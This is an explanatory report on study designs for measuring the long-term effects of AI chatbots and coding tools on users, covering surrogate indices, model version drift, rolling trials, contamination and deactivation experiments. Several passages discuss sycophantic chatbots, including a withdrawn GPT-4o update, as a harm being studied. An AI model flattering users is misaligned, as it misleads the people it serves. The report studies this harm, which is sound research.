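Researchers who can't wait for a late outcome may use a *surrogate outcome*, an early measurement used to predict it. In cancer trials, for example, tumour size can stand in for survival. But a plausible surrogate can predict the outcome poorly. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with a persuasive AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition. But when the researchers compared different models and conversation types, the effects on attitudes were uncorrelated with the effects on behaviour. Measuring attitudes alone would not have shown which versions were best at getting people to act.

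Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into one prediction. Their method needs a short trial and a separate set of older data. The trial records who received the treatment and how they were doing early on. The older data record early measures and the late outcome for other people, and need not include the treatment at all. The researchers then take these steps:

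1. Use the older data to fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early measures and from characteristics such as age.
2. Apply that model to everyone in both arms of the short trial.
3. Subtract the average prediction in the comparison group from the average prediction in the treatment group.

Let $W$ be the treatment (1 for people given the AI system and 0 for the comparison group), $S$ the early measures, $X$ the characteristics measured before treatment and $Y$ the late outcome. Let $P$ show whether a person belongs to the experiment ($E$) or the older, observational data ($O$). The surrogate index is the expected late outcome for a person with given early measures and characteristics:

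$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S=s,\ X=x,\ P=O].$$

In a randomized trial, the estimated long-term effect is

$$\hat{\tau} = \mathbb{E}[\mu(S,X) \mid W=1,\ P=E] - \mathbb{E}[\mu(S,X) \mid W=0,\ P=E].$$

This equals the true long-term effect only if three assumptions hold. The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of", and the conditions after the vertical bar are held fixed.

- *Unconfoundedness*: $W \perp (Y(0),Y(1),S(0),S(1)) \mid X,\ P=E$. Here $Y(1)$ and $S(1)$ are what a person's outcomes would be with the AI system, and $Y(0)$ and $S(0)$ what they would be without it. Among people with the same characteristics, who gets the system must have nothing to do with these possible outcomes. Random assignment takes care of this.
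- *Surrogacy*: $W \perp Y \mid S,\ X,\ P=E$. Once researchers know someone's early measures and characteristics, knowing whether that person had the AI system adds nothing to the prediction of the late outcome.
- *Comparability*: $P \perp Y \mid S,\ X$. People with the same early measures and characteristics have the same distribution of late outcomes in the trial as in the older data.

The method also requires overlap, because it can't make trustworthy predictions for people in the trial if nobody in the older data resembles them. Athey and colleagues prove that the main assumptions have no testable implications when the trial lacks the late outcome and the older data lack the treatment. Researchers then have to defend the assumptions with outside knowledge or find additional data.

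Here is an invented example. After one month, a companion chatbot has lowered loneliness by 0.10 points compared with no chatbot, and has raised total chatbot use by 5 minutes a day. In older data on chatbot users, each extra point of loneliness at one month predicts 0.5 points more loneliness at one year, and each extra minute of daily use predicts 0.02 points more. With a linear model, the predicted effect is the sum of each early effect multiplied by its weight:

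$$0.5 \times (-0.10) + 0.02 \times 5 = -0.05 + 0.10 = +0.05.$$

The chatbot makes people less lonely after a month, but the index predicts that it will make them slightly lonelier after a year. Someone who looked only at early loneliness would have predicted a lasting benefit of 0.05 points.

The prediction depends on the weight for daily use. If that weight were 0.01 instead of 0.02, the predicted effect would be zero. The 0.02 might largely reflect heavier use by people who were already getting lonelier. If additional use did no harm, the correct weight would be zero and the chatbot would still lower loneliness after a year. Randomizing access to the chatbot in the trial did not remove this bias from the older data.

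The prediction of $+0.05$ also fails if the chatbot affects loneliness in a way that neither early measure captures. Suppose users gradually stop trying to see friends, which adds 0.10 points by the end of the year but doesn't yet affect their loneliness or minutes of use at one month. The true effect is then $+0.15$, three times the prediction. If the chatbot instead encourages people to join clubs, and this eventually takes off 0.08 points, the true effect is $-0.03$, a small benefit rather than the predicted harm. A larger trial would make the estimate of $+0.05$ more precise but would not correct the error.

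*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that both of these failures can produce a *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the early measure and worsens the late outcome. Adding more early measures makes it less likely that an effect will bypass them all, but it doesn't remove the bias from unmeasured traits that influence both early and late outcomes. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) tries to address this bias with a modified version of the method.

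The surrogate index has worked well in some tests. Athey and colleagues used data from a job-training programme at four sites in California. They set aside the long-term outcomes from Riverside and predicted the programme's effect there from early results, using the other three sites as the older data. Predictions from six quarters of data came close to the actual effect over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller for the effect on employment. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from the index after the first month were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months.

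Industry experience is more mixed. Sigerson and colleagues report that it is often hard to find a better predictor than the early value of the outcome itself, at least for making the right decision. In a 21-month experiment at Pandora, researchers tried many ways of estimating long-term effects from observational data. The estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. The workshop participants also warned that confidence intervals for surrogate estimates can be much too narrow, because they don't account for the risk that the assumptions are false.

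### Why AI systems are a hard case

To learn how loneliness at one month predicts loneliness at one year, researchers need people who started using a chatbot at least a year ago, when it may have had a different model, less memory or no voice. Comparability requires this relationship to be the same for users of the new system. A long-running survey, such as the 12-month loneliness panel mentioned earlier, could supply the weights for this prediction, but they would be based on the systems people used during the survey.

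What an early measure predicts can change when the system changes. Athey and colleagues give the example of online advertising. If the older data come from informative adverts, people who click are probably interested in the product and more likely to buy it. A new clickbait advert might attract just as many clicks without interesting anybody in the product, so a prediction based on the older data would overestimate sales. Similarly, the users who felt understood by an older chatbot might have been the ones who got thoughtful advice, while users of a sycophantic chatbot might feel understood because it agrees with them. The same rating for feeling understood at one month could then predict quite different outcomes a year later.

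Continued use is a further difficulty. A training course ends, but chatbot users may keep using the system for the other eleven months, and that use can affect them in ways that nobody could have measured at the end of the first month. Sigerson and colleagues point out that permanent changes to a digital service violate the usual surrogacy assumption for this reason, and they list the problem as unsolved. An early measure could still capture part of the eventual effect, but researchers would need another way to estimate the rest.

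Learning the weights from earlier randomized trials would avoid much of the bias in observational data. The workshop participants preferred this approach, but it requires at least as many long experiments as there are early measures in the index. The invented example would need at least two. The year-long trial of Rosie would provide only one, and Rosie is not a companion chatbot.

Even a single long trial would help researchers check a surrogate index built from other data. They could predict the one-year result from the first month's measurements, as Athey and colleagues did for Riverside, and then compare the prediction with the actual result. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nobody can validate a surrogate index without at least some long experiments. Once an index has been validated, short trials could replace some long ones, but only for systems similar enough to those in the long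 trials. By the time a year-long trial ends, the company may already have changed the system.

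## When the AI system changes during the study

*Version drift* is change in the AI system during a study, whether the company replaces the model or alters the instructions, safety filters or tools around it. A tablet in a drug trial has the same ingredients throughout, but a chatbot may change even while its name and app stay the same.

The AI system can change even during a short trial. Active Site's trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One of the researchers involved, writing in February 2026 for METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, counted four launches of frontier models (the most capable of their time) during those weeks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in the AI group gained access to two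 of the new models, GPT-5 at the 28th of 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 at the 35th.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into a capabilities index. GPT-4 held the top place for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks. At that rate the lead would change three or four times during a six-month study and about seven times during a year-long one. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of lead, so some of the 17 models were nearly equal to the ones they replaced. The index covers every company's models, so it shows how quickly a finding about the best available model goes out of date. It doesn't show how often any one chatbot changes, and participants in a trial often use a single product.

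Companies don't announce every change to their models. A cybersecurity researcher told Paskov and colleagues that when the team began designing its experiment, public models would run code and install software tools. Later, what was supposedly the same model refused many more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. The researcher warned that a team running a three-month study could miss such an update and unknowingly compare results from different versions of the model.

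### Updates for some participants and updates for everyone

The damage an update does to a study depends on which participants receive it. Paskov and colleagues warn that a study's internal validity is at risk if participants have materially different versions at the same time. Suppose a trial compares a warm chatbot with a neutral one, and the company updates only the warm one in the third month. Any later difference between the groups could come from the warmth or the update, and recruiting more people would not help separate the two effects.

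A gradual release can cause a similar problem within a single group. If paying subscribers get a new model first and also use the chatbot more, a comparison of heavy and light users is partly a comparison of two models. The researchers could still compare everyone offered the chatbot with a group that has none, but they would measure the average effect of a mix of versions, in proportions they might not know.

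An update that reaches all participants at once can leave the comparison between groups intact, provided it changes nothing for the comparison group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives an example where this condition fails, in which a major release mid-study leads people in the comparison group to start using public AI tools. Even when the condition holds, the study measures the effect of a changing system over a particular period, which may not be what the researchers set out to measure.

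Updates that reach everyone cause a further problem in long studies. If all participants start on the same day, they all get the new version after the same length of use. A harm that first appears in the fifth month might have taken five months to develop, or it might come from a model introduced that month. Staggering the start dates helps, because some people will then get the new version in their first month and others in their fifth. In the year-long trial of Rosie, enrolment lasted 14 months, so the earliest participants finished their year before the last ones joined.

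### Three estimands

Researchers who expect the system to change have to decide which effect they want to estimate. Let $Y(v)$ be a person's outcome when using version $v$, and $Y(0)$ their outcome without the system. A study could then have any of three estimands:

- *The effect of one fixed version*, $\tau_v = \mathbb{E}[Y(v) - Y(0)]$. A company or regulator deciding whether a particular model should stay on the market needs this one.
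- *The effect of access to whatever is current*. If each version's effect begins and ends with its use, the average over the study is $\sum_v w_v\,\tau_v$, where $w_v$ is the share of the study during which version $v$ was current. It answers the question of what a product did to its users over a given period.
- *The effect of one behaviour, held constant across versions*, $\beta_v = \mathbb{E}[Y(v, b{=}1) - Y(v, b{=}0)]$, where $b$ is 1 if the system has the behaviour, such as sycophancy, and 0 if it does not. If $\beta_v$ is about the same for several versions, the finding may well hold for the next one.

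Here is an invented example. A six-month trial compares a companion chatbot with no chatbot and measures loneliness every month. The company releases three versions, each current for two months. The first has no effect on loneliness, the second raises it by 0.1 points and the third by 0.3. The average over the study is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.3) \approx 0.13.$$

The estimate of 0.13 is correct for access to the product over those six months, but it doesn't match the effect of any version and is less than half the effect of the one in use when the trial ends. Someone who saw the monthly results without knowing about the updates would see the effect grow from zero to 0.1 and then 0.3, and might conclude that loneliness builds up with use. They would then think a permanent ban on the chatbot was as sensible as a return to the first version, although returning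 to the first version would be enough.

Now suppose the researchers had also randomly assigned the users of each version to a sycophantic or an impartial setting, and that users in the sycophantic setting were 0.2 points lonelier in every version. The effect of sycophancy would have stayed the same while the effect of the whole product changed from zero to 0.3. This design needs more participants and enough control over the model to change one behaviour without changing others.

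The weighted average is no longer valid if effects carry over from one version to the next. People who became attached to the second version may react to the third differently than people who have used only the third. The trial would then measure the effect of using those three versions in that order, which no future user is likely to repeat.

In Active Site's trial, participants in the AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI and switch between them. The trial therefore estimated the effect of access to whatever those companies offered between June and August 2025, with the safety classifiers switched off. It can't isolate the effect of GPT-5, because everyone in the AI group received it at the same time, with 12 sessions left. Changes over time don't show whether the newer models were better, either. Hong and colleagues found that AI users' belief that the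 models were helping them fell between the second week and the eighth, even though GPT-5 had arrived by then. But the tasks had also changed, and participants had had longer to discover the models' mistakes.

*Principles and Guidelines* advises researchers to state the treatment, the estimand and the study period in any causal claim, rather than say only that AI improves performance. This modest requirement would keep readers from mistaking 0.13 for the effect of the current chatbot.

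### Findings about retired models

Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* that conventional randomized trials are poorly suited to AI because they are too slow. A trial often takes several years from design to publication, and by the time researchers have shown that a model works, it may already be outdated. The paper is about software that predicts medical risks, but the argument applies at least as well to chatbots. If the invented trial had tested only the first version and correctly reported that it was harmless, that result would have been of little use to people using the third version.

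Researchers can't easily update such a result. They can rerun a benchmark on a new model, but a human trial would need a new group of participants, as one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out. If the new trial finds a larger effect than the old one, the model may have improved, or people may have become better at using it.

A trial can remain useful after its models are retired, because some of what it measures doesn't depend on them. Active Site, for example, measured how well novices do without AI, and found that 6.6% of the internet-only group completed the core sequence of tasks. The researchers had assumed 18.8% when they planned the trial, and in a companion survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12.0%. The METR post describes novices' baseline ability as previously a major point of disagreement, and argues that knowing it will make later results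 easier to interpret, for example if a future trial finds that AI raises success by 15 percentage points. Baselines also go out of date as people's habits change and ordinary software comes to include AI, but more slowly than results about particular models.

A trial on an old model can also test whether benchmark scores predict how much a model helps people. OpenAI's o3, one of the models available in Active Site's trial, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, yet access to the models made no significant difference to how many novices completed the core tasks. This gives evaluators reason to doubt that a high score on such questions means a large benefit to novices, even for later models. It is harder to say how much doubt is appropriate, because so few people finished the core tasks that, by Hong and colleagues' calculation, the trial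 had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Learning how much more a higher-scoring model helps people in practice would take several trials, with models that score differently.

Findings about a model's behaviour can still apply after the model is replaced. A trial of sycophancy, for example, remains relevant if later chatbots are also sycophantic and people still respond to flattery in the same way. The persuasion experiments described earlier give this some support, because two models had effects that partly lasted, though to different extents. The direction of an effect seems more likely than its size to carry over to a new model.

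Researchers can partly check whether an old trial's results apply to a new model without recruiting participants. They can run the same test conversations on both models and count how often each one endorses a bad plan. If the new model does so half as often, the old trial probably overstates the new model's harm. Finding out whether people still respond the same way to the same amount of flattery takes another human trial.

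Some medical evaluators follow a stricter rule. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026), an evaluation of software that finds suitable clinical trials for patients, treats any substantive change to the model, prompts or search component as a new version that needs local revalidation before clinical use. The rule is practical there because researchers can do much of the testing on stored patient records. If every chatbot update required a new year-long trial, no current chatbot would have a valid result.

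### Keeping the version fixed

Researchers can avoid version drift by keeping the system the same for the whole study. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends fixing the model version. Medical standards for AI trials also cover updates. According to Fosset and colleagues' summary, SPIRIT-AI requires a trial's protocol to specify the model version and how the researchers will handle updates, and CONSORT-AI requires the published report to describe any updates.

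An academic team can't guarantee that a company will keep a model running. Paskov and colleagues therefore propose that AI providers promise to keep a version unchanged for the length of a study, and give it an identifier that covers the whole configuration as well as the model. They also suggest giving researchers access to *snapshots*, or stored versions, through secure research environments, so companies wouldn't have to release sensitive models to the public. These proposals depend on the developers' cooperation. Researchers don't need it if they run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on their own computers, but most people use other products.

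Some parts of a system are hard to freeze even with the company's help. A chatbot that searches the web, for example, will find different pages each week. In the trial-matching evaluation, the researchers fixed every component for tests on past cases, including the list of clinical trials. For new patients, they used a list refreshed weekly and recorded the versions of the other components. A team studying a commercial chatbot could similarly track changes by sending it the same questions every week and saving the answers. The team would then have a good chance of noticing an update, though it couldn't prevent one.

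If a study keeps participants on one version of a model, its results apply more narrowly as time passes. After a year, participants may be using a model that hardly anybody else uses, and they will have more reason to try a newer one on their own. The company may also withdraw the version for good reason. A trial fixed to the GPT-4o update of April 2025 would have kept people talking to a sycophantic model after OpenAI had removed it for everyone else.

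Changes outside the system can also affect a study. Fosset and colleagues give the example of software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. International guidelines redefined sepsis in 2016, so both ordinary care and the outcome being measured would have changed during a trial running at the time, even if the software had stayed the same.

Snapshots are also useful after the study ends. To test whether a new version is more harmful than an old one, researchers could recruit new participants and randomly assign them to the two versions at the same time. Both groups would be equally familiar with AI, so a difference between them would come from the versions. Without a snapshot, researchers could only compare the new version's users with participants in an earlier trial.

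*Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) proposes *dynamic deployment*, in which a medical AI system keeps learning from new data and from its users during the trial while researchers monitor it continuously. The treatment being tested is the system together with its method of updating. This design suits a hospital that intends to keep updating its software, but it won't show which version caused a harm.

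*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests a cheaper check for organisations that can't run a full trial. They can first run a language model alongside existing work in a "shadow" deployment, recording its output without acting on it. They can then release it to a limited number of users under stopping rules set in advance. Before any participant uses a new chatbot version, the same procedure could reveal that it refuses more requests or flatters users more.

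### In-depth trials every six months

According to the METR post, companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release, while a rigorous trial can take many weeks. Its author, giving a personal view, thinks a trial for every release is infeasible. He or she instead proposes running in-depth randomized trials about twice a year, each testing several models together, and continuing to test every new model with benchmarks. The trials would show how far the benchmark results could be trusted.

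The proposal applies only where a company can reverse a release to a meaningful degree. If a trial shows that a model helps people do something dangerous, the company can strengthen the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers, but not on one whose files people have already downloaded. The proposal also excludes cases where the stakes between trials are intolerably high or the next trial is too far off. Being able to reverse a release helps only if the safeguards are ready, and the author notes that those against chemical and biological misuse probably took teams of engineers months to develop.

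The post is about misuse. The condition is harder to meet for harm to users, because the effect on people would have to be reversible too. A company can withdraw a companion chatbot in an afternoon, but people who have come to depend on it will remain dependent, and losing it may distress them.

A twice-yearly schedule also suits short exposures better than long ones. An eight-week trial fits easily between rounds. If exposure lasted a year, two trials would always be running at once, and the results of each would be for models at least a year old. Six-monthly trials could still supply baselines and be used to test benchmarks, but either the exposures would have to be short or the results would arrive late.

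### Rolling trials

The METR post also mentions a "continuous" trial, in which researchers keep recruiting participants as new models come out, for periods when decision-makers constantly need evidence. Such a *rolling trial* adds a new *arm*, or group of participants, for each new version without restarting the study.

Medicine already has trials of this kind. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) explains that a traditional trial focuses on a specific treatment, while a *platform trial* focuses on a disease and evaluates treatments as they become available. RECOVERY, a British trial, compared a series of treatments with usual care for people in hospital with COVID-19. REMAP-CAP began with severe pneumonia and later added treatments for COVID-19. A platform trial for AI would focus on a possible harm, such as emotional dependence, and evaluate model versions as they become available.

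A rolling trial might start with one version of a chatbot and a comparison group without a chatbot. When the company releases a second version, the researchers add an arm for it and randomly assign each new participant to the first version, the second or the comparison group. Arms running at the same time can share a comparison group, so the researchers need fewer people than they would for separate trials. But people already in the first arm need to keep using the first version until their months of exposure end, even after the company has replaced it, so a rolling trial with long exposures needs snapshots as much as an ordinary trial does.

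If a trial adds an arm for a new version of the system, that arm needs a comparison group recruited over the same period. Suppose the comparison group recruited in the first half of the year scores 4.0 for loneliness, and the one recruited in the second half scores 4.4, because it is winter or the trial has started to attract lonelier people. Users of the new version, all recruited in the second half, score 4.3. They are 0.3 points lonelier than the earlier group, which makes the new version look harmful, but 0.1 points less lonely than the group recruited alongside them. Random assignment makes groups comparable only when participants could have been assigned to either one, and nobody who joined in the first half could have received the new version.

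Leaving out the earlier comparison group wastes data, so statisticians have developed models that adjust for changes over time. These models make better use of the participants but depend on assumptions about how the changes affected each arm. *Bayesian integration G-formula for platform SMART designs allowing for adding new treatments* (2026) cites several of these methods and deals with trials that randomize the same people more than once while adding new treatments. In a chatbot study with this design, researchers could randomly assign people who had spent six months with one version either to stay with it or to switch to the next. They could then measure how the update affects existing users, who may react differently from new ones.

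According to *Challenges in Statistics*, the difficulties of platform trials include defining the estimand and making multiple comparisons. If eight harmless versions were each tested at the usual 5% threshold, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 34%. At the 0.5% threshold that *Principles and Guidelines* recommends for novel claims, the chance would be about 4%, but the trial would need more participants to detect a real harm.

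Slow outcomes are a more serious obstacle. RECOVERY's main outcome was death within 28 days, so its researchers could soon tell whether a treatment was working. *Evaluating Efficiency of Platform Trials Under Delayed Outcomes Using Treatment Throughput* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much efficiency a platform trial loses when outcomes arrive late. A rolling trial that recruited 100 people a month to an arm and measured them after a year would have 1,200 people in that arm before the first one finished. If it also added an arm for every model that took the lead on Epoch AI's index, it would have opened about seven more by then. Researchers could open fewer arms by adding a version only when test conversations show a marked change in the behaviour they are studying. They could also close an arm early if results from its first few months looked bad, though they would then be relying on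 those results to predict the harm.

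## Keeping a comparison group when most people use AI

A rolling trial that compares using a chatbot with not using one has to keep finding people who will go without, and a year-long trial has to keep its comparison group off chatbots the whole time. Both get harder as more people come to rely on AI. Some participants who promise not to use chatbots do so anyway, others are affected through people around them who use chatbots, and many people won't join such a trial.

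### Contamination, spillover and selection

*Contamination* occurs when people assigned to go without the AI system use it or a similar one. In a study of writing skill, for example, a student in the comparison group might ask a chatbot to outline an essay. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected much more cheating in AI trials than in drug trials, where the comparison group probably can't get the drug.

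Contamination usually makes an effect look smaller. Suppose a year with a writing assistant lowers people's scores on an unaided test by 10 points. If everyone in the AI group uses the assistant and 30% of the comparison group secretly does too, the comparison group's average falls by 3 points and the trial finds a difference of only 7. Researchers who know the 30% figure can use the complier formula given earlier to recover the true effect, $7/(1-0.3) = 10$, if the assistant affects secret users as much as everyone else. If only 10% of the comparison group admits to using it, the formula gives $7/(1-0.1) \approx 7.8$.

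*Spillover* is an effect of AI that reaches participants through other people. A student who never opens a chatbot may still copy the essay structure that a friend got from one. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees worried about this most in classrooms, laboratories and workplaces, where people naturally exchange information. Spillover can also hide a harm. If people with a companion chatbot stop calling their friends, and some of those friends are in the comparison group, both groups get lonelier and the difference between them understates the harm. Monitoring the comparison group's computers would not detect this, because nobody in the group has broken the rules.

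*Selection into a study* happens before random assignment. A programmer who relies on AI all day may decline to join a trial that could take it away, so those who join may rely on it less. The comparison between the trial's two groups can still be fair, but it measures AI's effect only on people who joined, and the effect on those who declined may be quite different. A larger sample recruited the same way would have the same problem.

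### METR's two trials with software developers

METR ran two trials with similar designs, the first from February to June 2025 and the second from August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe the first. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. The trial randomized tasks instead of people:

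1. Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI.
3. The developers did the work, usually recording their screens, and reported how long each task took.
4. The researchers compared the times, using the forecasts to adjust for difficulty.

They defined the effect as a percentage change in time,

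$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI forbidden}]} - 1,$$

so a negative number means that AI saved time. Over 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, $S$ was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The developers, mostly using the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models, had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Even after the trial, they thought it had cut it by 20%. Without the tasks done unaided, METR would have had only the developers' own mistaken estimates.

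Becker and colleagues also had to decide what counted as working without AI. They forbade autocomplete tools that use language models but allowed search engines, some of which use AI. As more ordinary software includes AI, researchers who want a comparison group without it will have to take away more of the tools people normally use.

Because the trial randomized tasks, nobody had to give up AI completely, and the researchers could compare each developer's work with and without it. The same design is of little use for measuring harms that build up in a person. A developer who lost skill through months of AI use would also be less skilled on the tasks done without AI, so comparing the two kinds of task would not measure the loss.

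METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones provided data on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time among the returning developers (interval from −38% to +9%) and 4% less among the new ones (interval from −15% to +9%). METR thinks it likely that AI now speeds developers up, after slowing them down in the original trial, but calls its data an unreliable signal and only very weak evidence of the size of the change.

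More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR in a survey that they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Another avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

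METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some developers. It believes higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the selection, but the two changes happened at the same time, so the trial can't show how much of the problem better pay would have solved.

Other problems arose after random assignment and can make the comparison itself unfair. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. If developers gave up on the tasks that would have taken longest unaided, working without AI would look faster than it is. Developers also found it hard to report their time when they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. METR judged these problems less severe than the missing developers and tasks.

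### How withheld tasks bias the result

Imagine that AI saves 50% of the time on 40% of a developer's work, measured in hours without AI, and 10% on the rest. The true average saving is

$$0.4 \times 50\% + 0.6 \times 10\% = 26\%.$$

If the developer withholds all of the first kind of work, the study finds a saving of 10%. Random assignment works perfectly for the tasks the developer does submit, and repeating the study with a thousand similar developers would only make the 10% estimate more precise.

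The same bias can hide a trend. Suppose that a year earlier, AI halved the time on only 10% of the work, and the developer withheld that work too. The true saving would have been 14% that year and nearly double that a year later. The study would have found 10% both times, so researchers tracking the effect of AI over several years would conclude that it hadn't changed.

METR didn't measure the share of tasks its developers withheld, but thinks that selection affected only a minority of tasks and developers. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis of the data, provides some evidence that the withheld tasks matter. It estimates a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. Developers apparently had some idea of where AI would help, so the tasks they withheld because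 they wanted to use AI were probably ones where it would have helped more than average.

METR's later work uses evidence that doesn't need a comparison group. For an exploratory analysis, METR (2026) gave a language model 5,305 records of seven staff members' sessions with the coding tool Claude Code and had it estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimated time was about 1.5 to 13 times the actual time, depending on the person. People use a coding tool mainly where they expect it to help, so selection biases these figures upward, the opposite of its effect in METR's trial. METR therefore treats the figures as a soft upper bound, whereas it considers the trial's estimate likely to be a lower bound.

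METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median gain they reported in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times across three questions. The first trial is a good reason to treat such answers with caution. In a separate report on progress at Anthropic, METR estimated the effect of AI from trends in the company's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff polls there suggested that people worked up to 12 times faster, which METR considered very weak evidence. None of these methods includes a comparison group of similar people randomly assigned to work without AI.

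### Paying users to stop

If nearly everyone already uses AI, researchers can create a comparison group through a *deactivation experiment*, in which they pay existing users to stop using a product for a set time. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, did this with 625 ChatGPT users in the United States. To qualify, participants had to have used ChatGPT for at least a month, use it for at least 15 minutes a day and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week.

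The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to stop using AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day. They gave the second group a short break partly to reduce *demand effects*, which arise when participants give the answers they think researchers want. If only one group had taken a break, its members might have guessed more easily that they were supposed to feel better. The researchers also intended the short break to make dropout more equal, but more people dropped out of the one-day group than the 14-day group.

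A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new conversations, including those on other devices. The researchers also asked participants whether they had used any AI assistant. Among those who completed the final survey, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group had complied fully. Someone who used an assistant other than ChatGPT on a phone and didn't admit it would have counted as complying.

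Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. The 14-day group also reported more social support and more frequent in-person contact. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so Zhao and colleagues suggest that it may replace small exchanges such as asking a relative for a recipe. In about 8% of written responses, people in the 14-day group described turning to others for something they would otherwise have got from AI. About 42% reported little or no change in their social interactions.

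Two weeks after the break, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. This doesn't show that the benefit grew, because fewer people answered the follow-up survey and the researchers analysed it with a different model. The 14-day group also said they were still using AI less, although the usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference. The follow-up may therefore have measured the effect of continuing to use AI less as well as any lasting effect of the break.

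The result needs replication. Its *p*-values of 0.03 and 0.02 would not meet the 0.5% threshold from *Principles and Guidelines*, and the loneliness scores came from people who knew how long they had gone without AI. The Jerusalem Post's *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows* reports that the paper had not been peer reviewed and that an OpenAI grant helped pay participants, though the company had no role in the design or analysis.

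### Why stopping need not mirror starting

Zhao and colleagues estimated the effect of stopping, which may differ from the effect of starting in reverse. Let $Y(\text{used, continued})$ be the loneliness of someone who has used a chatbot for a year and carries on, $Y(\text{used, stopped})$ their loneliness if they then stop for two weeks, and $Y(\text{never used})$ their loneliness if they had never started. The two effects are

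$$\text{effect of stopping} = \mathbb{E}[Y(\text{used, stopped}) - Y(\text{used, continued})],$$

$$\text{effect of starting} = \mathbb{E}[Y(\text{used, continued}) - Y(\text{never used})].$$

The effects of starting and stopping are equal in size and opposite in sign only if stopping returns people, on average, to where they would have been without the chatbot. Suppose the average loneliness score is 4.0 for people who never used it and 4.5 for the same people after a year of use. If two weeks without the chatbot is too short to revive lapsed friendships, the score might fall only to 4.4, and the experiment would find a harm of 0.1 instead of 0.5. If people miss the chatbot, the score might rise to 4.7, and the chatbot would look beneficial even though it had made them lonelier.

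Loss of skill is even harder to study this way. A programmer who performs badly in the first week without AI may have lost skill, or may just need time to get used to different tools. A long break would help separate the two, but the programmer would be practising again during it, so some of the lost skill might return before anyone measured it.

Stopping ChatGPT use affected loneliness more among people who had used it for longer, as would be expected if the social effects build up over months or years. But people were not randomly assigned to start using ChatGPT early or late, so early users may differ from later ones in other ways.

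Deactivation studies have selection bias too. Zhao and colleagues recruited people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded many of those who depend on it most. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR calls this weak evidence, partly because a language model estimated the salaries, and suggests that future surveys actually take away some respondents' access for a month.

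Occasionally a government takes access away from everyone. *AIDev* (2026) cites a study that estimated developers' productivity fell by 6.4% during a temporary regional restriction on language models. Such a ban also covers people who would never volunteer for a deactivation experiment. But researchers can't choose when it starts or how long it lasts, and people may find ways around it.

### Phased rollouts and stepped introduction

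In a *phased rollout*, a company releases a system to some users before others. The people still waiting can serve as a comparison group without having to give anything up. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this an underused opportunity, since companies often can't give a new product to everyone at once anyway. A study could work as follows:

1. Before the release, researchers measure the outcome for everyone who will eventually get the system.
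2. The company releases it to one group, ideally chosen by lot.
3. The researchers measure both groups again at regular intervals and compare their changes.
4. The comparison ends when the last group gets access.

If the company doesn't randomize the order in which groups get access, researchers must assume that the groups would have changed in the same way without the system. That is plausible if the order depends on server capacity, for example, but not if the most eager or most troubled users get access first. The comparison also requires that people still waiting don't change their behaviour in anticipation or start using another AI system.

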